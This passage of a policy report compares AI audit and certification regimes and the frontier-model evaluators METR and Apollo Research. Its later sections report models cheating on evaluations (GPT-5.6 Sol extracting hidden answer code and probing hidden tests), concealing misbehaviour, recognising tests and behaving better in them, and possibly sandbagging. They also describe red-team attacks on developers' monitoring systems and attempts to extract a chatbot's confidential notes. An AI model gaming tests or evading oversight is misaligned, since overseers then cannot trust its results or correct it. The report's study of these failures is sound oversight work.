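Publishing simple numbers also lets outsiders find mistakes. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Most of these came from one firm's audits of one vendor's tools. In other reports, the selection rate did not match the counts in the same table. Outsiders could not have found these errors if the auditors had published only a statement that the tools were fair. But the errors suggest that an auditor can't be presumed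 competent at even a simple calculation, which an accreditation exam could easily have tested.

The calculation is only as reliable as its data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. The rules also allow test data when there are too few real records. In at least one audit, the test applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the ratios gave no information about the tool.

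The law measures too little, but it could measure more and still be clear. Auditors could report a separate ratio for each job, use the employer's actual cut-off score, and give a range that allows for missing data. They could also add age groups where employers have the data. An outsider could still check the arithmetic.

Validity is harder to add because an auditor would have to compare the tool's scores with how well people later did the job, and the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by auditors who have published reports under the law, adds reviews of governance and risk to the calculation because they consider numbers alone insufficient. Such reviews can reveal problems that the ratio does not, but they depend more on the auditor's judgement, so accreditation would matter more.

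A much better measure would have done little about the employers that published nothing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, which would make a missing audit easier to notice. They also want such laws to have a wide enough scope. That scope would have to depend on what the tool does, or employers could still exempt themselves. A pass mark would give the ratio more force, but it would also create a stronger incentive to pick favourable rows of data, so the city would first need someone other than the employer to check the data.

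## Accredited AI certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

Two regimes use accredited or officially designated assessors for AI, unlike New York, which does not accredit anyone to audit hiring software. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, an organisation can choose to have the way it manages its AI certified. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require an outside assessment of some high-risk systems before anyone can sell them in the EU.

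### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier examines

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their likely effects on people. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems found. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as the origin and quality of data, event logs and information for users. The organisation states in writing which controls it applies and why it leaves out the rest.

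The certifier, which the organisation chooses and pays, reads these documents first. It then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents describe. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

The chatbot for job applicants must answer their questions without revealing the reviewers' notes. Its developer might list disclosure as a risk, make 500 attempts to extract the notes before each release, and allow at most five to succeed. The certifier can ask for the results from the last eight releases and see who approved each one. If two sets of results are missing, any competent auditor would count that as a failure to follow the procedure. If all eight are there and within the limit, this part of the management system passes.

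An applicant might then get the notes by asking in Portuguese, and the certificate would still be valid. One control requires the developer to document how it tests its systems and by what criteria, but the standard doesn't set the criteria. A certifier can question a limit of five disclosures, but the standard contains no lower figure to enforce. The developer would endanger its certificate by ignoring the applicant's complaint, but not by releasing the model after following its own procedure.

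### What competence the certifier needs

Certifiers of management systems in any field follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, whereas FedRAMP's assessors follow the inspection standard ISO/IEC 17020. In July 2025 ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. The British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (BSI, 2025), sets specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff on the ground that the market is new. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (EVS, 2025), a notice from the Estonian standards body, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as the areas where AI raises its own difficulties. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria when they examine a certifier.

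ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, ten months before ISO published the competence standard for certifiers. That first certifier was Schellman, which also assesses cloud services for FedRAMP.

An auditor who meets these criteria should be able to tell whether a company's account of its AI risks is plausible and whether its data controls make sense. FedRAMP's assessors have to attack the service, but an auditor can complete a management-system audit without sending the model any requests. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is therefore good evidence that a firm can audit an AI company's management, but weak evidence that it can break the company's models or judge how they behave.

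### AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent

A newer certificate, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents. Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers AIUC-1 audits, says that ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work or how severely the agent fails when they don't. The comparison is accurate, though Sensiba has a commercial interest in making it.

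An AIUC-1 audit combines a review of documents with technical tests of the agent. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, announced in August 2026 that its agent platform had earned the certificate after more than 900 tests. That is far more testing than a management-system audit requires, but it is a modest sample for a system in heavy use. If the tests had been 900 random requests from ordinary use, and the agent had passed them all, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 300. Tests that imitate attackers can find faults much faster than random requests, but they don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

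AIUC updates the standard every quarter, and certified agents undergo new tests just as often. Quarterly testing suits learned systems better than a yearly assessment, since developers replace models often and attackers find new methods. But a company could install a new model the day after a test and run it for almost three months before the next test. Retesting whenever the model changes would close that gap but cost more.

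In October 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination of the company's controls. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Journal of Accountancy reports that the offering is being piloted and is expected to launch fully in early 2027.

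Pairing technical evaluators with assurance professionals makes sense because they know different things. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Desai, who runs AIUC-1's first authorised auditor, Schellman, calls the joint offering promising but warns that better methods can't make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence.

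AIUC-1's arrangements for independence are harder to judge. As an insurer, AIUC has a reason to want accurate tests, but it also earns more if more companies get certified. A consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large American companies helps shape the standard, and as buyers of AI agents they should want it to be strict. But KPMG joined the consortium when its own platform was certified, and an AIUC co-founder described the certification as "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" between the two companies. KPMG could therefore help write a standard that it is certified against and sells services related to. FedRAMP would probably want some of these roles kept apart, though the overlap doesn't show that the tests were lenient.

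### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 the anonymous DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the compliance start-up Delve of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms to rubber-stamp. The allegations cover ISO 27001 certificates and reports under SOC 2, the accountants' half of the joint offering. Both concern information security, not AI, but ISO 27001 audits follow the same general rules as ISO/IEC 42001 audits and depend just as heavily on records that the client supplies.

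Delve sold software that used AI agents to collect evidence and write reports, and it promised certification in days instead of weeks or months. Inc. magazine's *The Delve Scandal* reports that a co-founder told the magazine in January 2026 that Delve had more than 1,000 customers. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, from another compliance vendor, puts the price of a package with both certificates at as little as $6,000 to $15,000, far below what specialist auditors charge. The Gujarat audits also sold for less than it cost to do them properly, though a low price doesn't necessarily mean a bad audit.

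The allegations rest largely on leaked draft reports. According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, and all 259 reports covering a period of months recorded no security incidents. Some of this could be innocent, since auditors use templates and small companies often go months without an incident. If each of the 259 had a 99% chance of a clean period, the chance that all of them did would be about 7%. At 95% each, it would be less than one in 500,000.

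The most damaging allegation is that the auditors' conclusions were filled in before clients had submitted a description of their company. If that is true, they cannot have been based on an examination. These remain allegations, and *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, treats them as such. It also points out that companies that relied on the certificates may face the liability if the certificates are flawed.

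To improve SOC 2, the AICPA proposed changes to the criteria that accountants use, and its peer review board issued guidance to help reviewers spot risks in SOC 2 work, the Journal of Accountancy reports. Peer reviewers could catch a firm that signs identical reports by comparing several clients' reports, but a buyer who sees only one report is unlikely to notice.

### Which systems need an outside assessor in the EU

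The AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

For most of the listed uses, the provider makes this assessment itself. A notified body, an assessment firm that a member state has formally designated, comes in only for certain systems:

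| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems: remote identification, categorisation of people, emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

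These dates come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for products. It also removed machinery from the products to which most of the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly.

For hiring software, New York requires an outside auditor for a narrow calculation, while the EU sets much broader requirements but lets the provider check its own compliance. According to the Act's recitals, the EU limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had too little experience with such systems. Limiting their role for that reason seems wise, but self-assessment gives them no opportunity to gain the missing experience.

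Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption gives providers a reason to sell early, as Microsoft did with GCC High. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant design change.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises large language models under the Act's separate rules for "general-purpose" models. Notified bodies don't assess the models themselves.

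### How a firm becomes a notified body

A firm applies to the designating authority in its own country. To show that it meets the Act's requirements, it can submit a certificate from the national accreditation body or other documentary evidence. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it is not. Accreditation is therefore a faster route into the EU scheme, but it is optional, unlike in FedRAMP.

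Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors can't take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do anything else that might compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy. This looks stricter than FedRAMP's service-by-service rule, but the provider still normally chooses and pays the notified body.

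Article 31 requires a firm to have permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff who understand data, the relevant types of AI and the Act's requirements. If the firm subcontracts work, it must know enough to evaluate the subcontractor's work.

The 2026 amendments make this more specific by tying each designation to codes for types of system. Separate codes cover machine learning on structured data, on signals and audio, on text, and on images and video, as well as generative AI and systems that learn from their environment. A firm could qualify to assess face recognition without qualifying to assess a chatbot. This is a sensible response to a young and divided field. However, the national authority still has to decide what an assessor of generative AI should know, and that question has no settled answer.

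The amendments also make it easier to use existing assessment firms. A body that already assesses medical devices or lifts can assess the AI in those products once its authority has checked it against the main independence and competence rules of Article 31. The body must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Such firms' product knowledge and long audit experience are valuable, but knowing how an infusion pump fails is not much help in assessing a model that misreads scans from one hospital's machines.

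### The assessment under Annex VII

Annex VII of the Act, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, sets out the procedure for biometric systems that go to a notified body:

1. The provider applies to one notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another. It submits its quality management documents and a technical file on each system.
2. The notified body checks the quality management system, including the procedures for design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents.
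3. It examines the technical file, which describes how the provider built, trained and tested the system. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, the provider must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
4. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
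5. If all this is not enough, it can ask for access to the model, including the relevant parameters.
6. It issues a certificate, or refuses and gives detailed reasons. If the training data were the problem, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.
7. After certification, the provider reports any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether it needs a new assessment. The body also audits the quality management system periodically, and can test the system again when it does.

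This procedure is much better than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit for finding out how a system behaves. The assessor examines both the process and the product, and must run its own tests when the provider's are poor. The rule on changes is also stricter than FedRAMP's, which lets a provider add a model to an approved AI service and tell its customers afterwards. Notified bodies must inform one another when they refuse a certificate, so a provider can't quietly take a rejected system to a more lenient firm. Most assessment steps, including those on access to data and models, also apply to AI in regulated products.

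Access to the model is much harder to get than access to the data. The assessor must need it to judge whether the system complies, and must have exhausted all other reasonable ways of finding out and shown that they were insufficient. It must also make a reasoned request, and access remains subject to trade secret and intellectual property law. Providers have good reason to want these limits, because anyone who copied the parameters would have the product itself.

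But a hidden fault may give the assessor no reason to ask for white-box access. If the model behaves well in every test, the tests will look sufficient even if they can't detect the fault. An assessor could argue from the start that it needs white-box access because no set of outputs can rule out a particular fault. It is unclear whether a provider would have to accept that argument, and the question can't be tested in practice until the rules apply in December 2027.

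The problem is less serious for face recognition than it would be for a chatbot, because the assessor can know in advance whether two photographs show the same person. To support a claim that the system wrongly matches different people less than once in 100,000 comparisons, the assessor needs about 300,000 comparisons without an error. Photographs of 1,000 people can be paired in almost 500,000 ways. Each face appears in many of those pairs, though, so the pairs aren't independent and the uncertainty is larger than it would be if they were. Even so, the EU has mostly reserved this procedure for systems that an assessor can learn a good deal about from their outputs. Emotion recognition is an exception, because people often disagree about what a face expresses.

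For a few systems, the amendments change who picks the assessor. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, for example, the AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the provider pays that body directly. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw it immediately. This resembles Gujarat's reformed audits, where plants pay their auditors but don't choose them. It gives the notified body a reason to please the Commission as well as the provider, though the amendments don't provide for the random assignment or rechecks used in the Gujarat trial.

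### Missing standards and assessors

An assessor needs more specific requirements to test against than the Act provides. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, without giving a number. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail in harmonised standards, and a system that conforms to them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

Most of these standards don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. So the EU has a finished standard for the part of the assessment that most resembles ISO/IEC 42001, but not for the parts that cover the behaviour of the system itself. This order is not surprising,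 since it is easier to require a company to test its model than to define what counts as passing.

Until the relevant standards are ready, a provider of a biometric system can't use them to avoid assessment by a notified body. Demand for notified bodies may therefore be highest when they have the fewest standards to assess systems against. The standards will also settle much of what the Act left open, so it matters who writes them. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

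It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act, but the process appears to have been slow. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, some states had not formally confirmed the national authorities that the Act requires. When the European Commission proposed the amendments later that year, it cited the missing standards and delays in designating both authorities and assessment bodies. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports similar delays for the firms that assess medical devices. FedRAMP started from an established list of security controls, whereas the EU has to write the requirements and designate the assessors at the same time. The postponement gives it until the end of 2027.

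### Whether to certify the process or the behaviour

The best argument for certifying a company's process is that an auditor can check it. Two auditors looking for the test results of eight releases will agree on whether the results exist, but they may well disagree on whether a chatbot's evasive reply disclosed a confidential note.

A process also stays in place when the model changes. If a developer releases twelve versions in a year, an assessor who tests one learns little about the other eleven, but a procedure for testing every release applies to all twelve. A good process can also find faults that a single test would miss. A model might pass a test of 10,000 requests but then fail 3,000 times a day in use. Even if users report only one failure in a hundred, the company will receive 30 complaints a day, and if its complaints procedure works, it will soon know about the fault.

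This argument is convincing for faults that users notice and the company can fix before they do much harm, but much weaker for faults that nobody sees. A rejected applicant doesn't know that the software ranked an equally good candidate higher, and a person who gets a model's help with a weapon won't complain about it. When a harm is rare and very serious, waiting to learn from the first incident may be too late.

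The argument also depends on the company's own tests being good. An auditor can confirm that a developer made 500 attempts to extract the notes, all in English, and that every release passed. But an auditor chosen for knowledge of management systems may not know enough about models to judge whether 500 attempts in English are enough. Records are also easier to fabricate than behaviour, and if the allegations against Delve are true, inventing a convincing set took very little effort.

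Process certification would be more reliable if the certifier also reran some of the company's tests. It could pick two past releases without warning, have the company load the archived models, and supervise a repeat of the recorded tests. A large difference in the failure rate would suggest that the records were wrong. The certifier could then add tests of its own, for example in Portuguese, to see whether the company's were too easy. Annex VII already lets a notified body do something close to this during its periodic audits, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require it of a certifier. Reruns would raise the price of a certificate, so a company that wanted only the certificate would have a reason to choose a cheaper certifier that skipped them. Accreditors would therefore have to require reruns of every certifier.

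## Outside evaluators of frontier models: METR, Apollo Research and government institutes

A small group of specialists already tests the most capable AI models, often shortly before release. They know far more about model behavior than the accredited firms that audit management systems. But this work has no established accreditation, and developers mostly decide what the evaluators may see.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

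METR, an American non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donations provide most of its funding. It accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a lot of free access to the companies' models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Tech Policy Press had described philanthropic money as too unpredictable and small to support the field, which may still be true for less well-known evaluators.

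Apollo Research specialises in "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Its finances are closer to a 3PAO's, because it generally asks clients to pay a market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out both fees that depend on the result and grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates.

Taxpayers fund both the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release and helps fund METR, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Both countries belong to NAAIMES, a ten-member evaluation network whose best-practice document (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. Public funding means the institutes don't need to charge developers fees, but both have worked by agreement with developers and so still need their cooperation.

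Governments also have their own reasons not to publish results. In the AI Security Institute's summary of the network's work, Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards.

### What developers let them see and publish

According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant evaluators access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR and Apollo Research have published enough about four recent projects to compare the terms.

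METR has evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In November, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

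| Project | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of the model, its unedited reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR on four developers | Their most capable internal models, unedited reasoning, private information on how they use and monitor AI | No company could veto the report, but each could redact its own information or withdraw silently |
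| METR on research at Anthropic | Internal data on training and computing power, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

These terms haven't improved steadily. METR didn't need anyone's approval to publish the four-company report in May 2026, but a month later it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

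METR disclosed that Anthropic had used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, so that other developers wouldn't see it. In a commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the access but suggests that Congress should ask for the full version. The public can read METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, but can't check much of the reasoning behind it.

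Some secrecy is reasonable because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Evaluators with this kind of access can find a good deal in a short time. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Another three-week exercise later that year, with a colleague from Redwood Research, targeted OpenAI's monitoring system. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

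### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to know whether the model could fully automate AI research and whether it had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

METR's main measure was the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

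OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. METR had access only through an interface, so it didn't have white-box access. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had used for the four-company report.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

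| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The upper end of the middle estimate, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Seven months earlier, it had been able to estimate a horizon for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

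METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below the Critical level. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion seems reasonable, but METR's own main test did little to support it, and some of the supporting evidence came from OpenAI, the company being evaluated.

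METR's evaluation focused more on what the model could do than on what it was inclined to do. OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported them, since the company would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. It would be difficult to base a pass mark on this argument, since fewer detected incidents could mean either that a model misbehaves less or that it hides misbehaviour better.

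### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research ran into a different difficulty when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, before Anthropic released the model in February 2026. In a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026), Apollo said its preliminary testing had found no "instances of egregious misalignment".

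Apollo gave no formal assessment, though a less careful evaluator might have reported that result as a pass. The model often said it thought it was in a test. The system card, Anthropic's published account of the model and its safety tests, explains that Apollo therefore didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken considerable time.

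In accounting, an auditor who can't get enough evidence about a company's accounts can issue a "disclaimer of opinion", a statement that the auditor has reached no conclusion. According to ProPublica's source, Microsoft's assessors also thought they had too little evidence but said so only in private. Apollo's refusal is a good sign of its independence, especially since it generally charges for its work. An AI certification scheme should let assessors issue such a disclaimer without penalty.

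### What evaluation awareness does to the evidence

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters for certification because the model may then behave differently than it does in use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems typically detect tests and behave better in them. Models might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which would make them look safer than they are.

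Models are good at spotting tests. The Decoder describes a study by Apollo Research and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 0.95 at telling tests of AI agents from real tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* reported that OpenAI sees the same ability in its newer models.

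Anthropic's narrower measure is how often awareness of being tested affects what the model does. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity during each simulated conversation, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

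The critique *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) includes these figures and points out that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A certifier would need that estimate most. An assessor with only the model's outputs couldn't produce even the 43% figure, because it depends on white-box access.

Tests are weaker evidence when the model can recognise them. If an assessor makes 1,000 requests and sees no failures, the model's failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. But if the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only about 100 of the requests are evidence about ordinary use, and the failure rate there could be as high as 3%. In practice the assessor doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, so it can't make this correction.

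METR also reviewed the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". In addition to the model's answers, METR had the unredacted risk report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's replies to more than two dozen questions.

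But METR marked itself "Uncertain" about one of Anthropic's main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. Much of that assessment used artificial scenarios, including "honeypots" that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, and METR expected models to recognise them as artificial. METR also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It added that it would have been less confident overall if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A certifier assessing a model before release would not have that evidence.

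More realistic tests might help. The AI Security Institute checked whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research, and has since worked on making its alignment tests more realistic. METR is also exploring realistic simulations, but says it is unclear whether they will be feasible. It may also look inside models for signs that they suspect they are being tested, or ask companies to track misbehaviour in real use.

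In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce found that models tended to be more cautious when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the person. This strengthens the case for assessors to run unannounced checks through ordinary customer accounts, so that models are less likely to recognise them.

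### How quickly an evaluator's competence expires

METR's tests also go out of date. The tasks behind its original time horizon mostly took people eight hours or less. METR introduced a larger set in January 2026, but by that winter's progress report the best models could already do nearly all of it. Once models can do nearly every task in a test, it gives only a lower bound on their capability.

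*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's results on newer and harder tasks. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year and about a hundredfold in two years, which is the longest a FedRAMP assessor can go between full reassessments. An accreditor that tested how well evaluators used a fixed set of tasks would soon be testing them on obsolete ones.

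Replacing the test tasks is slow and expensive. An evaluator who times two specialists on each of 50 week-long tasks has to pay for about 4,000 hours of skilled work, roughly what two people work in a year. By the time the specialists finish, the next model may be able to do most of the tasks.

METR has therefore added open-ended tasks that a computer can't mark automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations useful. This suggests that AI won't immediately solve the shortage of evaluators by designing evaluations for them. Scoring open-ended tasks also depends on human judgement, so two competent evaluators are more likely to disagree about a score.

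Some of an evaluator's skills should still be useful when the current tasks are obsolete, such as understanding sampling, telling a real solution from a cheat and knowing when the evidence is too weak. An accreditor could test these skills with recent records of models at work, but it would need to replace the records often and employ people who can mark the answers.

### What a security assessor or accountant could do

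These skills overlap with those of older professions. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated partly by exploiting bugs in the test environment, which penetration testers are trained to look for. A good accountant is used to tracing a company's claims back to evidence and asking what is missing. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions. An auditor with some statistical training could have found those faults without having tested a model.

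The biggest gap is in test design. A security assessor starts from a list of controls, and an accountant from accounting standards. An evaluator has to decide which behaviour would be dangerous, build a situation in which the model might show it, and draw out the model's full ability. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the evaluator has to judge whether the model is incapable of it, refused, or detected the test.

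A team could combine these professions, but it might need to be large. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. That may be too strict, since an auditor rarely needs to be able to do the client's job. Still, a team with nobody who understands reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) would struggle to tell whether the rewards had encouraged deception.

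### Independence when the developer controls access

METR refuses company money, which removes the pressure that distorted the Gujarat audits, but it still depends on good working relationships with the developers. The Frontier Risk Report acknowledges that this affected METR's judgement about which redactions to challenge. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

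These are small concessions, and METR stands by its conclusions. It has also published much that was unwelcome to developers, including the critical review in May. But METR could lose access for its next project if it is too harsh, and it has little leverage over developers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate".

A more serious weakness is that a company that disliked its results could have withdrawn from the four-company exercise without the public knowing, much as some New York employers paid for bias audits and then didn't publish them. A certification scheme would have to announce each assessment when it began and report if the developer ended it early.

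Evaluators can do some work without the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023, of which 12 involved the developer. The other three covered models whose weights anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen). With a closed model, an outsider can test the released version but can't see unreleased versions or the company's records.

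Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small pool. One contributor to METR's 2025 time horizon paper had since joined Anthropic, according to an author's note. Someone who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though this move is no evidence of bias in the paper. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. With so few evaluators, even a one-year wait would keep some of the best-qualified people from working.

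Shares create a similar problem. Former employees of AI companies may own stock worth far more than an evaluator's salary, and a harsh report could reduce its value. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. This is the right rule, though it excludes people who are hard to replace when a subject has only a few experts. Anthropic's recent stock market listing should make it easier for its former staff to end the conflict by selling their shares, once they are free to do so.

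Working inside a company could make evaluators less independent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside frontier developers, with the same kind of access as the developers' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo gave the example of auditors who go to Friday staff drinks and then have to criticise their friends. Amodei would let evaluators publish their findings, with redactions allowed for security, legal privilege and proprietary information, but not merely because a finding was unfavourable. Edwards still expects disputes over redactions to be political and commercial.

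If one of these organisations did poor work, a regulator would have few replacements to choose from. FedRAMP can stop accepting a 3PAO's reports and expect that firm's clients to find another, but a regulator that suspended METR might find nobody else with the same experience of measuring AI agents. The organisations also have ties to one another. The UK institute helps to fund METR, and staff of both METR and Apollo Research contributed to Brundage and colleagues' auditing proposal. Such ties are normal in a young field, but they make it harder to find an unconnected assessor to check another's work.

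### AEF-1 and the evaluators' view of their work

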